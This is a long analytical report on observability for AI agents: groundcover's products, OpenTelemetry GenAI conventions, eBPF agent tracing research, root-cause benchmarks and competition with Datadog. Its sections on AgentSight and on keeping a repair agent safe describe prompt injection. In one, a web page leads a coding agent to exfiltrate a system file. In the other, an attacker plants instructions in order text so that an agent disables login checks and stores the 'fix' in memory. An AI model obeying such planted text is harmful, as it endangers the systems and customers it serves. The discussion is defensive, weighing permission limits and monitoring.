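  execute_tool find_refund  80512    0.1 s                              0 refunds
  chat                               1.6 s      5,400   100   $0.0177   ok
  execute_tool find_refund  80512    0.1 s                              0 refunds
  chat                               2.3 s      5,600   200   $0.0198   ok
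```

The agent called `find_refund` three times with the same order number, but the tool needs the return number. Each call returned an empty list instead of an error, so every step counts as a success.

The fourth and fifth model calls only requested the same lookup again. Together they cost 3.5 cents, about 42% of the total. The agent sends the whole conversation so far with every call, so the input grows and each turn of a loop costs a little more than the last.

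An alert for three identical tool calls in one trace would catch this loop, but it would miss the wrong answer if the agent had looked up the wrong number only once. Quality scores are meant to help catch such errors. Grafana attaches them to conversations and can alert engineers when the share that passes drops below a threshold. But a judge model might well pass this conversation, since the reply agrees with the empty lookup. The model would need to check the shop's record of returns to detect the error.

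### What groundcover captures

groundcover launched a product for monitoring language-model calls in August 2025. Its sensor already reads encrypted traffic, so it can recognize a request to a model provider and extract the details. They include the full prompt and response, the token counts, the delay, any error and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, according to groundcover's *LLM Observability*.

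groundcover (2026) announced an extension on 22 April, at no extra charge. It added traces of multi-step agents, more accurate costs and support for Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for running models. The product is now called AI Observability.

The kernel sensor still captures only individual calls, so for the refund question it would produce six records of model calls. It might also record requests to the tools if they are separate services, but it would not join the records into the trace above. A customer who wants to know "which agent triggered which call" has to add OpenTelemetry instrumentation, according to groundcover's *AI Observability*. Without that instrumentation, an engineer could still find the loop by opening the sixth prompt, which contains the whole conversation. This works for one complaint but is a poor way to find every conversation with a loop.

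groundcover's announcements are less clear about this limit. At the launch, the company said that customers could monitor every tool call and session "without modifying application code", as APMdigest's *groundcover Introduces LLM Observability* reported. The April release promises "complete agent execution traces" and doesn't mention that they require instrumentation.

The release also conflicts with the documentation on support for Google's models. According to the release, automatic capture extends to Vertex AI with "zero instrumentation". However, the documentation lists only OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock as providers that the sensor detects, and groundcover's *Privacy Controls* gives Google's Gemini models as an example of what it doesn't detect. A customer on Google Cloud should assume that it needs OpenTelemetry unless groundcover can demonstrate otherwise. New Relic's kernel-based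 tool does detect Gemini, according to the company's *eBPF AI monitoring*.

Capture from the kernel had other gaps this spring. *Deep Dive into the OTel Normalizer groundcover built for GenAI (Part 2)* (Dotis, 2026), a post on groundcover's site, calls kernel capture "still maturing" and lists compressed, truncated and streamed responses as cases the company's engineers were working on. Many chat products stream their responses, sending text piece by piece as the model produces it, so the streaming gap was more than a minor exception, though groundcover may have fixed it since.

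The sensor's main advantage is finding model calls nobody knew about, such as those from a test system or a program bought from another company. groundcover also stores every model call by default, but samples ordinary traces. A company could reasonably start by using the sensor to find which programs use models, then instrument the agents that matter most.

### A standard that keeps changing

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define a standard name for each piece of this data. Without them, a chart that adds up `input_tokens` would miss every program that reports the same number as `prompt_tokens`. The conventions also cover tool calls, agents and quality scores, although OpenTelemetry only carries the scores and something else has to assign them.

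OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still unfinished. In May 2026 their status was "Development", with no public date for a stable version, according to Greptime (2026), which sells a telemetry database. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June so they could develop independently. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Wang works at TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI traffic.

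The names have already gone through three generations. For example, the prompt field changed from `gen_ai.prompt` to `gen_ai.input.messages`. Dotis writes that most production traffic still uses the first generation, and that software supporting only the newest would fail on more than 90% of it. That is a vendor's estimate, but OpenTelemetry's own rules make slow adoption likely. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells existing libraries not to change the version they produce by default, so that upgrades don't break customers' charts. Dotis expected the newest generation to become dominant between April and October 2027.

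Two programs may use the same name for different quantities. For example, providers often charge less for prompt tokens cached from an earlier call, but they count those tokens differently. Suppose 5,400 of the 5,600 input tokens in the agent's last call came from the cache. OpenAI would report 5,600 input tokens, including the cached ones, while Anthropic would report 200 and list the 5,400 separately. Software written for OpenAI's method would subtract 5,400 from Anthropic's 200 and get a negative number of full-price tokens.

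groundcover corrects for this by adding the cached tokens back for Anthropic and Bedrock, according to Dotis (2026), in *Lessons from Building an OTel Normalizer for GenAI (Part 1)*. It also translates 26 spellings of providers' names into 15. This work is useful to customers, since an error in it produces a wrong bill without any warning. But it also makes OpenTelemetry less portable than it sounds. A company that moves to another vendor can keep its instrumentation, but its costs and charts may change if the new vendor translates the data differently.

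### Following what an agent does

Instrumentation inside an agent also misses some activity. If the agent runs a script, the trace may show that the script succeeded but not which files it opened or where it sent them. Researchers have used eBPF to capture these missing details.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both an agent's encrypted conversation with its model and the operations that follow on the machine. It links the two by following every process the agent starts, looking for operations within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and matching file names or commands in the response to those in the operations. A second language model then checks the combined record for problems.

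In one test, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with incorrect arguments and getting the same error. AgentSight detected unusual resource use, and the second model identified the loop. In another, a hidden instruction in a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged them as an attack. Each test was a single demonstration, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the system misses a problem or raises a false alarm. An engineer would need both rates before relying on its alerts.

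AgentSight can also fail to link an effect to the agent that caused it. If an agent creates a scheduled job that runs an hour later, the system's scheduler starts the job, so it is not one of the agent's own processes, and it runs far outside the time window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label for the original model call to any file the agent writes. When another program opens or runs the file, the label passes to that program. The researchers traced a delayed attack back to its source this way, but have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to follow an effect.

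Both groups measured how much longer Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took to finish three tasks:

| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's average overhead was 2.9% in both tests. That agreement is encouraging, but each figure comes from only three or five runs, and model response times vary a lot. In the 2026 test, compilation was 0.1% faster with a reduced version of AgentLoupe than with no monitoring, which can only be noise. The results suggest that this kind of monitoring adds little overhead for one coding agent on one machine. They provide little evidence about a server that handles thousands of conversations at once, and neither group tested groundcover's sensor.

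### Storing prompts

Prompts are sensitive because people type almost anything into them. The refund conversation could contain a name, an address and a complaint about a medical condition. An agent also adds whatever its tools return, such as the customer's full order history. *A code toolkit raised $300 million this month* (Rojas, 2026) points out that a log of everything an agent reads and writes can become a target for attackers.

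OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default, and New Relic's kernel tool has a separate setting for capturing them that is also off by default. groundcover stores full prompts and responses unless the customer changes the settings, according to the setup guide for its *AI Observability*. Because the data stays in the customer's account, this is less risky than storing it with a hosted vendor. But many companies would still be better off with collection off by default, so that they don't record their own customers' conversations without realizing it.

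groundcover offers two ways to store less. One keeps token counts, costs and delays but removes the text. The company calls it "best-effort", because tool arguments and error messages that repeat the prompt can remain. The other discards all records of model calls, and groundcover describes it as a hard guarantee. Yet it covers only calls that groundcover recognizes as model calls. The sensor treats a request to Gemini or to a company's own model as ordinary web traffic, so its prompt could still end up in storage unless the customer adds a rule for that address.

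Some features also send the text elsewhere. groundcover's optional Semantic Intelligence feature sends conversations to the customer's default AI provider to work out what users wanted and whether they got it, although groundcover says on its privacy page that "nothing is sent to external services". When a Grafana customer uses a model as a judge, Grafana sends the prompts and tool calls to that model's provider.

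Leaving the text out makes faults harder to find. Without tool arguments, an engineer would see that the agent called `find_refund` three times but couldn't tell that it used the same number each time rather than checking three different returns. A sensible compromise for the shop would be to keep tool names and a scrambled fingerprint of their arguments, which would reveal repeats without storing customers' details. It would keep full text only for a short time or in test systems.

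### Why did the agent do it?

groundcover's documentation says that full instrumentation shows "not just what your AI costs, but how it thinks". That goes too far. A trace can contain the explanations that a model wrote, but it cannot establish that they are the real reasons for what the agent did. As Wang notes, these traces do not expose a model's private reasoning.

Suppose that before the second refund lookup, the model wrote that the first might have failed because of a temporary fault. The trace shows that this text came before the lookup, but not that it caused the lookup. The model might have repeated the lookup anyway, perhaps because the shop's instructions tell it to double-check refunds. AgentSight's second model has the same limitation, since its account of why an agent misbehaved is an interpretation of the record.

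An engineer can test the explanation by changing the circumstances. If the tool replied that it was working normally and had found no refund, an agent that really suspected a temporary fault should stop repeating the lookup. If it kept repeating the lookup in most of, say, 20 runs, the stated reason would probably be wrong. Traces are much better for checking an agent's claims about its actions than its claims about its reasons. If the agent told the customer it had searched by return number, the trace would show that it had not.

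### Is telemetry "doubling every few months"?

This unsourced claim from groundcover's funding announcement implies fast growth. Data would grow fourfold in a year if it doubled every six months, and sixteenfold if it doubled every three. At the faster rate, the company with 200 hosts would go from 2 terabytes of logs a day to 32 within a year.

No independent survey or measurement appears to support a rate like that. Kerner (2026), in *Groundcover raises $100M as observability pivots from monitoring to AI infrastructure*, also reports that telemetry is multiplying but gives no figure. The closest figure, which SiliconANGLE attributed to Chronosphere and others, is annual growth of more than 250%, but it covers only logs and is at the slow end of "every few months". The cost and complexity problems in the Elastic and Grafana Labs surveys are consistent with fast growth but don't measure its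 rate.

Model calls alone are unlikely to produce such growth at most companies. The refund conversation used about 25,000 tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, storing every prompt and response in full would take about 100 kilobytes, as much as 100 ordinary log lines. The company with 2 terabytes of logs a day would need 20 million such conversations a day to double its telemetry. groundcover stores all model calls because, according to its documentation, they are "low-volume compared to typical service traffic".

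Agents could add much more telemetry indirectly. Each tool call can set off requests to many other services, and agents that write code may help companies release more software, which produces its own telemetry. These effects are plausible and could be large at companies that use agents heavily, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of them.

Telemetry volume also depends on customers' choices, such as whether to sample. b.well's volume grew tenfold at least partly because it stopped sampling, so the increase is weak evidence that its systems were producing more data. groundcover could provide better evidence by reporting how much telemetry its typical customer generated per host, before any sampling, a year ago and now.

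## Can AI agents find and repair faults, and do they need complete data?

On a benchmark from October 2026, the best AI agents identified the faulty part of a system in more than 85% of cases. Whether they need complete telemetry is much less clear, because nobody seems to have published a direct test. The answer matters to groundcover, which sells an agent and argues that agents need a platform like its own.

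### How groundcover's agent works

groundcover launched the agent as AI Mode at the KubeCon Europe conference in March 2026, according to Cloud Native Now's *groundcover Launches BYOC AI Mode to Keep Observability Data in Customer Clouds*, and now calls it Agent Mode. Kerner describes it as a built-in assistant that lets engineers troubleshoot without writing queries by hand. If an engineer asks why Swiss-franc checkouts are failing, it works roughly like this:

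1. The browser sends the question to an agent service in the customer's deployment, along with the page, filters and time range the engineer has open.
2. The agent writes queries in gcQL, groundcover's query language for logs, metrics, traces and events.
3. The database does the searching and counting, so the agent gets a result such as "50 failures, all in CHF" instead of the raw data.
4. The agent service passes the relevant results to a language model, which asks for more or writes an answer.

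The agent's queries run with the engineer's own permissions, and the engineer can open each query to check it.

At launch, the model ran only through Amazon Bedrock in the customer's AWS account. groundcover has since added Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, so customers on those clouds should no longer have to send telemetry to Amazon. APMdigest's *groundcover AI Mode Released* reported that customers pay the model provider for tokens, with no markup from groundcover, and can set a limit for each user or team. Agent Mode itself comes with every paid plan.

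groundcover's *Agent Mode* lists what the agent can produce inside the platform. It drafts dashboards and alerts, and writes rules that parse logs or discard them. Outside the platform, it can act in tools such as GitHub, Slack, PagerDuty and the coding tool Cursor, using the engineer's own credentials. None of the ready-made connections in groundcover's *Connectors* is for restarting a service or changing Kubernetes directly, though administrators can add other tools.

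These connections weaken the claim in groundcover's *The AI that investigates your stack, from inside it* that prompts, logs and traces "never leave" the customer's infrastructure, because Slack has a copy of any evidence the agent posts to a Slack thread.

On 19 November 2026, groundcover added Agent Investigations, a shared workspace for engineers and several agents. *Groundcover launches Agent Investigations, a shared workspace for AI agents and engineers* (Riley, 2026) explains that an investigation starts automatically when an alert opens, or at an engineer's request. An Investigator agent lists possible causes and tests them against the telemetry. For the failed checkout, it might check whether the bank is slow or the currency service has no Swiss-franc rate. A Moderator agent sends back any conclusion that lacks supporting findings, and only it can close a hypothesis. Outside agents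 such as Claude Code can contribute, and engineers can steer the work by replying in Slack.

A separate reviewer is sensible, but it can't supply evidence that neither agent looked for, and two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake. groundcover does not seem to have published accuracy figures for either agent.

### Diagnosis is only part of a repair

An agent can find the cause of a fault and still propose a bad repair. Suppose it finds that the currency service has no Swiss-franc rate and proposes using last month's rate. The errors would stop, but the shop would charge customers the wrong amount. Even a good repair has no effect until a person or program deploys it.

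*Meet @groundcover* (Dotis, 2026) describes a 13-minute checkout outage at a shop called ShopIQ. The agent found that someone had left a setting called `simulate_outage` switched on in the payments service. It drafted a ticket that identified the file, the line to remove and another service that had been hiding the errors, then asked for approval before creating it. The agent had found a cause and proposed a repair, but an engineer or a coding agent still had to make the change. The setting's name also made this an easy case.

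The instructions Dotis published for this kind of investigation require the agent to produce a file path and corrected code even when it can't search the company's code. In that case, the agent infers the path and notes the missing access. An engineer should treat the resulting fix as a guess.

The agent can also prompt Cursor to push a fix to the code repository, as in groundcover's example of a port number in the code that conflicted with the Kubernetes settings. At many companies, a colleague would still review the change before release, but where whatever reaches the repository is released automatically, the agent's prompt would be enough to release the fix.

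### How often do agents find the cause?

The best recent evidence comes from *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent on 90 faults from eight public datasets. The faults occurred in systems such as online shops, a bank and a telecom network. People had caused them deliberately, for example by overloading a machine. For each fault, the agent received the period when it occurred, an earlier period for comparison, a list of components and between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows of telemetry. The agent succeeded if its first answer named the faulty component. Random guessing would succeed 5.5% of the time.

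| Model and method | Correct first answer | Time per fault | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna with Codex | 68.9% | 69 seconds | $0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with database queries | 85.6% | 45 seconds | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 86.7% | 216 seconds | $1.32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex and more reasoning | 88.9% | 277 seconds | $0.26 |
| NSigma, a statistical method without a language model | 38.9% | | |

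Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote its own programs to analyze the data. Codex and the database agent let the model decide what to examine. On three cheaper models, they averaged 77% and 73%, while published agents that follow partly fixed procedures averaged between 16% and 53%. In one case, the data was complete enough, but a fixed procedure never read the logs, where a line about refused connections had jumped from 43 occurrences to 609.

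Cheaper models were also unreliable. GPT-6 Luna solved about a third of the faults in only one or two of its three attempts, compared with 7 to 8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Engineers would therefore do well to ask a cheaper model again, even when its first answer sounds confident.

Agents score lower when they have to explain more. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 cases covering 57 types of fault on two practice systems, a shop and a train-ticket service. Every agent could query the same recorded evidence from each faulty system, and had to identify both the right component and the right type of fault. The best of eleven models scored 78% on the shop and 68% on the ticket service, and the averages were 59% and 49%. Performance problems and faults in code were particularly hard.

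These tests are easier than a real outage in some ways. Bi and colleagues gave each agent the time of the fault, and almost every case had a single cause. They also excluded 56 of the 542 cases they screened because the faults left no evidence in the telemetry. That is reasonable in a test of diagnosis, but the benchmark therefore can't measure how often missing data makes diagnosis impossible. On the other hand, the researchers couldn't afford to test the strongest current models, such as Anthropic's Fable, which might have done better.

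A high diagnosis score is weak evidence that an agent can repair faults, so repair needs separate tests, such as those in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026). A fix may also pass its tests partly by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) cites research on coding agents in which 0.5 to 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model, reached a correct fix through chaotic or unchecked steps.

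### The argument for unsampled data

Azulay made groundcover's case in the post about its Series C. In steps, the argument is:

1. Agents can use far more data than people can.
2. Sampled data has gaps.
3. An agent that gets sampled data "acts on the gaps with total confidence".
4. Agents therefore need unsampled data.

Agents can search more data than a person can, and faster, but they can't read all of it. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) worked with half-hour periods that each contained about 2 gigabytes of telemetry. That is about 500 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so an agent has to work from search results, as groundcover's does.

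Better models also search less. With the same database tool, GPT-6 Luna queried 21% of the components in an average case and GPT-6.1 Sol queried 12%, yet Sol's accuracy was 14 points higher. This fits poorly with Azulay's description of an agent that "feeds on the flood". Data from the other 88% of components may still be worth storing, because the relevant components change from one fault to the next and nobody knows in advance which they will be.

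The harm from missing data depends a lot on how the company samples. A random 1% would probably miss all 50 failed Swiss-franc checkouts, while a rule that keeps failed requests would catch them. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of sampling on conventional fault-finding programs. One of these, ShapleyIQ, compares failing requests with healthy ones. It ranked the true cause first in 41% of cases with every trace, 56% with the 1% chosen by the team's own sampler, Gleaner, and 27% with the 1% chosen by the next-best sampler.

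Healthy traces also mattered. When the researchers' sampler picked varied traces but did not spread them across the system's endpoints, ShapleyIQ ranked the true cause in its top three in 21% of cases, down from 64%. Without normal requests to the same endpoint, the program had nothing to compare the failures with. The choice of sampler hardly affected another program, MicroRCA, because it relied on metrics that the researchers had calculated from all the traces.

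Whether agents ignore gaps in their data depends on the model and its setup. mABC, an agent that Bi and colleagues tested, declined to name a cause in 42 of 89 cases with GPT-6 Luna. In two of the datasets with few or no traces, it declined in 13 of 14 cases. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the same agent answered 85 of 90 cases and got only 18 right. Azulay's worry therefore applies much more to Claude Haiku 5.5 than to GPT-6 Luna.

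Complete data wouldn't stop an agent from being overconfident either. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without looking at all the available evidence for it in 33% of the shop cases and 29% of the ticket-service cases. A cheaper remedy may be to tell the agent what is missing. If a search for successful Swiss-franc payments finds none, the result could include a note that the database keeps only 1% of successful requests. The agent would then have less reason to conclude that every payment had failed.

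The first three steps are therefore partly true, but they don't show that agents need unsampled data. They support the weaker conclusion that agents need data that includes unusual cases, enough normal cases for comparison, and a record of what the company discarded. Complete data would meet that need, but a good sample might too.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested a current AI agent on the same faults with both complete telemetry and a well-chosen sample. Yang and colleagues used the most similar data, but they tested conventional programs. Given complete data, language models might do better than those programs because they can select which data to use.

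Bi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for groundcover's side. In one of their methods, a program selected the metrics, logs and traces that had changed most, and the model answered from that selection in a single step. This method averaged 65% on the three cheaper models, against 73% for the agent that could query all the data. The experiment can't show whether the agent did better because it had more data or because it could investigate in several steps.

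In another of their results, the agent with database queries had a 96% success rate on the ten cases that had only metrics, and 60% on the 17 that also had logs, traces and Kubernetes events. It is just as hard to tell whether this counts against groundcover, because the two groups come from different datasets and the faults with more data may have been harder.

Two other benchmarks do vary the data. *TraceBench* (2026) adds noise to artificial measurements, and agents generally became less accurate as the noise increased. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) removes kinds of information, such as the record of an agent's decisions, to find out which diagnoses remain possible. However, it covers failures of AI agents rather than ordinary services, and it does not test lower sampling rates.

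groundcover could run the missing experiment fairly easily. It could cause a few hundred known faults in a test system, store every trace, and then let its agent investigate each fault with the complete set, with groundcover's default sample and with a random 1%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's argument that its agent gives better recommendations because it works on full telemetry "rather than a sampled slice". With the default settings, however, the agent also works on a sample of the traces, although a good one.

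### More data or more context?

Extra data can make the signal an agent needs harder to find. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examined incidents at a bank. The faulty component was among those with abnormal readings in 99% of the incident periods, but it had the most abnormal readings in only 8%. Two other components triggered warnings about slow responses in 97 to 98% of periods when nothing was wrong. An engineer who knew the system would ignore those warnings, but an agent seeing them for the first time might blame the wrong component.

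Gopal and Krishnan tested how much such knowledge helps by giving GPT-5.2 the same telemetry with and without rules for telling one kind of fault from another. A program had written the rules from solved incidents on a similar deployment. A case counted as solved only if the model correctly answered every part of the question, which could include the component, the reason and the time the fault began to within a minute. The model solved 11 of 78 cases without the rules and 28 with them. It solved 33 when the researchers kept the rules but removed a fixed five-step procedure from its instructions.

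In an earlier check of 70 cases, the faulty component showed abnormal metrics in 69. So the model usually had some sign of the fault but failed to interpret it. An abnormal reading doesn't always identify the cause. GPT-5.2 is also weaker than current models, which may need the rules less. Even so, tripling the score without new telemetry is strong evidence that context helps, and nobody has reported a similar gain for an AI agent from turning off sampling.

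groundcover partly agrees. Dotis writes that telemetry is "half the picture", and that the rest includes who owns a service, what was normal last week and what the team decided six months ago. In the ShopIQ outage, the agent needed the code to name the line to remove. The failed checkout is similar. If a release at 13:40 had deleted the Swiss-franc rate, a record of that release would help more than another million traces of successful payments.

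Token costs are a weaker objection to keeping all the data as long as the database does the searching, because they depend more on how much data the model reads than on how much is stored. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 90,000 input tokens per fault when it queried the data, at a cost of 8 cents. When it had to read a prepared selection of the evidence instead, it used 242,000 tokens, at a cost of 64 cents.

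Automatic investigations could still become expensive. If an agent investigates 200 alerts a day, the bill is about $500 a month at 8 cents each. At the $1.32 that GPT-6 Astra cost with Codex, it is about $7,900, more than groundcover's $6,000 fee for 200 hosts. groundcover's costs will differ, but a customer with noisy alerts should set a token limit before turning on automatic investigations.

Raising the models' reasoning effort also made investigations take 1.5 to 7 times as long, and usually added only a few points of accuracy. During an outage, a fairly good answer after 45 seconds may be more useful than a slightly better one after five minutes.

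### Keeping a repair agent safe

An agent needs fewer permissions to investigate a fault than to repair it. groundcover's agent takes on the permissions of the engineer who started it, so it can't read or change anything that the engineer couldn't. This is a useful limit, but a senior engineer may have permission to do a lot of damage. It is also unclear whose permissions apply when an alert, rather than an engineer, starts the investigation.

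Microsoft gives its Azure agent its own identity, which a customer can restrict to read-only access. If the agent needs to change something, an administrator can let it use their permissions for that action. This seems safer than giving the agent all of an engineer's permissions from the start, though it will slow some repairs.

An agent that has permission to take an action may also need approval each time it does so. In Microsoft's *Run modes*, the agent either proposes each action and waits for approval, or acts and reports afterwards, and it needs the right permissions in both modes. groundcover lets customers block particular actions in a connected tool or require approval for them. Approval works only if the person reads what they are approving. An engineer who has to approve 60 harmless searches in an hour will probably approve a harmful change after them, so it is better to require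 approval only for changes.

AWS separates investigation from mitigation in its agent. During the investigation, the agent has to look for evidence both for and against its theories, and a running journal records its work. groundcover also keeps an audit trail of every action. These records help engineers see what an agent did, but they don't stop the agent from doing it.

Before allowing any automatic repair, a company should ask how it would reverse the change. Restoring the previous version of the currency service is usually easy, and the shop can try a fix on one of its ten copies first. But if the agent writes a rule that discards the wrong logs, an engineer who deletes the rule the next day can't recover the discarded logs. An agent could reasonably restart a copy of a service without asking, but a person should approve anything that deletes data or moves money.

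Agents should also treat the text in logs and traces as untrusted. Anyone who places an order with an online shop can put text into its telemetry, because groundcover's sensor may store the whole request. An attacker could write in the delivery note that the approved fix for an error is to turn off login checks, and the model might follow this as an instruction. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for its coding agent, warns that the results an agent reads may contain such instructions. Sampling would give little protection, because the attacker can send a request that fails, and many samplers keep failed requests.

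Snowflake offers automatic checks on what its agent reads and does, but warns customers not to rely solely on the check of the agent's actions because it can make mistakes. A stronger defense is to give the agent that reads the logs no power to change production. The agent could pass its proposal to a separate program that accepts only a short list of actions, such as restoring an earlier version. That program would reject a proposal to turn off login checks.

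An attack's effects could also outlast the investigation. According to groundcover's documentation, its agent keeps a long-term memory of facts about the customer's systems. If the agent stored the attacker's "approved fix" as a fact, it might suggest that fix again weeks later, after the original request had disappeared from the logs. Engineers therefore need to be able to read that memory and delete entries.

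## Who competes with groundcover, and how strong is Datadog's position?

Azulay told CTech that groundcover wants to replace Datadog, but that is a long way off. Datadog had revenue of $1.197 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If groundcover's annual revenue is $50 million, Datadog takes in that much in about four days. But because Datadog is so much larger, groundcover could grow for years by winning a small fraction of its customers.

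### A strong quarter and a falling share price

Datadog's third-quarter revenue rose 35% from a year earlier, according to the company's release, reproduced in Earnings Whispers' *Datadog Beat Expectations, Guides In-line* (2026). Datadog made an operating profit of $75 million, compared with a loss of $6 million a year earlier. About 4,860 customers were paying at least $100,000 a year, up 20%.

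AI companies have supplied a lot of Datadog's growth, so its other customers are a better test of the business's health. Revenue from those customers grew by a percentage in the high twenties in the third quarter, and growth sped up for the fifth quarter in a row, according to Lange (2026) in *Datadog Stock Crashes 14% Despite an Earnings Beat. Is It a Buy?* The release doesn't give this figure. Datadog's *FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026) already put this growth in the high twenties for the second quarter, up from 18% a year earlier, so any further improvement in the third quarter was small.

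Datadog's shares still fell about 14%, to about $189, on 4 November, the day of the results, according to SmartArena's *Datadog* (2026). Lange blames the fourth-quarter forecast. Datadog expects revenue of $1.19 to $1.20 billion, about the same as in the third quarter, which would slow annual growth to 25 or 26%. This is partly because several large AI customers renewed their contracts early, at lower prices.

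The forecast is less alarming than it looks because it counts only the minimum that Datadog's largest customer has committed to pay. That customer spent well above its minimum in the third quarter. Excluding that customer, the forecast implies growth in the low to mid 30% range. Datadog also tends to forecast cautiously. Third-quarter revenue was 5% above the midpoint of its August forecast, and if fourth-quarter revenue exceeds its forecast by as much, growth will be about 32%.

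The forecast was hardly news, either. Datadog's August forecast for the whole year already implied nearly the same number:

```
full year 2026, August forecast (midpoint)     $4.460 billion
first half, actual                           − $2.128 billion
third quarter, August forecast (midpoint)    − $1.140 billion

--------------
fourth quarter, implied                        $1.192 billion
```

Analysts also expected about $1.19 billion, according to Earnings Whispers. Investors had probably hoped Datadog would raise its fourth-quarter forecast after a good third quarter, but it barely did.

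The results also explain only part of that week's losses. Lange reports that the shares fell 32% over the week, so they had already lost about a fifth of their value before Datadog published its results. SmartArena warns against attributing the drop on results day to a single cause, and notes that Datadog also forecast a lower operating profit for the fourth quarter.

Datadog's dependence on one customer is a weakness, though. In August, it announced a renewal worth at least $100 million with its largest customer, an AI company that uses 17 of its products, but said the customer had started to use less. Datadog's shares closed 19% lower that day. SiliconANGLE's *Datadog shares plummet despite expectation-topping quarterly results* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the disclosure, and investors taking profits after a year in which the shares had risen more than 90%.

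Datadog doesn't say how much this customer pays, but the growth figures imply a minimum. If total revenue grows 26% and revenue from all other customers grows 31%, this customer must have supplied at least 4% of revenue a year earlier, even if it now pays nothing. The share could be much higher.

### Is volume pricing in trouble?

groundcover could point to the cheaper renewals as a sign that customers will no longer pay by volume. The public record doesn't support that.

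Datadog's management told analysts in November, in a remark Lange quotes, that it offers "better pricing" in these renewals while extending and increasing the customer's commitment. Suppose an AI company sends 100 units of data a month at $1 each and renews early at 80 cents. Datadog immediately loses 20% of its revenue from that customer and doesn't recover it until the customer sends 25% more data. If the customer's data doubles, Datadog earns 60% more than before. Because the customer still pays by volume after renewing, the discount is a reasonable bet if the customer is growing quickly.

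Such discounts don't seem to be new. On Datadog's August 2026 call, chief financial officer David Obstler said that most large customers commit to a minimum for a year or more and generally get volume-based prices, and that the company had long talked about this. So the renewals are good evidence that very large buyers can bargain, but this doesn't help a company with 200 hosts.

Datadog's retention figures show little sign of a revolt among ordinary customers. In the second quarter, the company kept a mid-to-high-90s percentage of existing revenue before counting expansion. Including expansion, existing customers were paying over 20% more than a year earlier. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 80% in the third quarter, the same as a year before. But the new prices took effect partway through that quarter at the earliest, so the fourth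 quarter will be a better test of the margin.

On Datadog's August call, Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs said finance chiefs "love to complain a little bit about their Datadog bills". Chief executive Olivier Pomel conceded that unpredictable charges for cardinality had been one of customers' longest-standing frustrations.

Datadog has responded with Infinite Cardinality Metrics, which it says lets customers add labels to their metrics at no extra cost. Under the older pricing, a shop that added a currency label could owe thousands of dollars more a month. If the new product works as described, groundcover loses part of its price advantage. Pomel said that Datadog had changed how it packages metrics to make this possible, and that it was still early. Customers would therefore need to check whether the base price has changed before assuming they will save money.

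The largest customer's cut in usage is harder to interpret. An analyst asked Pomel whether it came from a lower unit price or from lost business, and Pomel said only that usage had fallen. The customer may have built its own tools, moved some data to a rival or decided to collect less. Only a move to a rival would be encouraging for groundcover, and that rival could be another company.

### Datadog in the customer's cloud

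Datadog now sells its own bring-your-own-cloud product, BYOC Logs. According to Datadog, the log line about order 81734 would travel like this:

1. A program called the Observability Pipelines Worker, running in the customer's environment, receives the line and applies the customer's processing rules.
2. An indexer writes the line into an index file in the customer's object storage. A PostgreSQL database, also in the customer's environment, records where the file is.
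3. Other programs merge small index files into larger ones.
4. When an engineer searches for the order in Datadog's interface, Datadog forwards the query to the customer's environment. Programs there find the matching lines and return only those.

This is very similar to groundcover's design. Both companies leave the archive with the customer, and in both cases whatever an engineer looks at passes through the vendor's cloud. They differ in what they cover and who does the work:

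| | groundcover BYOC | Datadog BYOC Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Data kept with the customer | Logs, metrics, traces and Kubernetes events | Logs only, with metrics and traces announced |
| Who runs the storage software | groundcover | Mainly the customer, using Datadog's container image |
| Interface | groundcover's cloud | Datadog's cloud |
| What the vendor charges for | Hosts, with all data types included | Each product separately |

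For now, groundcover is a much better choice than Datadog for a company that has to keep all its telemetry in its own account. With Datadog, the log line for an order would stay in that account, but the trace of the same order would go to Datadog's cloud. groundcover's lead may not last, since Datadog announced in June that it would extend BYOC to metrics and traces.

groundcover does the maintenance but needs broad permissions, including the Owner role on Google Cloud and Azure. Datadog needs less access but leaves the customer's engineers with more to run. The storage software can open the connection to Datadog from inside the customer's environment, so the customer doesn't have to accept incoming connections.

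The price comparison depends on whether the customer needs traces. The company with 200 hosts and 2 terabytes of logs a day would pay groundcover $6,000 a month on the Pro plan. At list prices, Datadog would charge $9,200 a month for host monitoring and traces, before any fee for BYOC Logs. If the two cloud bills are similar, groundcover is cheaper whatever Datadog charges for logs. Without traces, Datadog's host monitoring costs $3,000 a month, so Datadog would be cheaper only if BYOC Logs cost less than five cents per gigabyte.

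Large companies are buying Datadog's BYOC product. Its biggest sale so far is part of a contract worth more than $30 million over several years with one of the world's largest online media companies. The product replaced an older commercial logging tool that handled petabytes of data. The contract also covers other Datadog products, so the price of BYOC is hard to infer from it.

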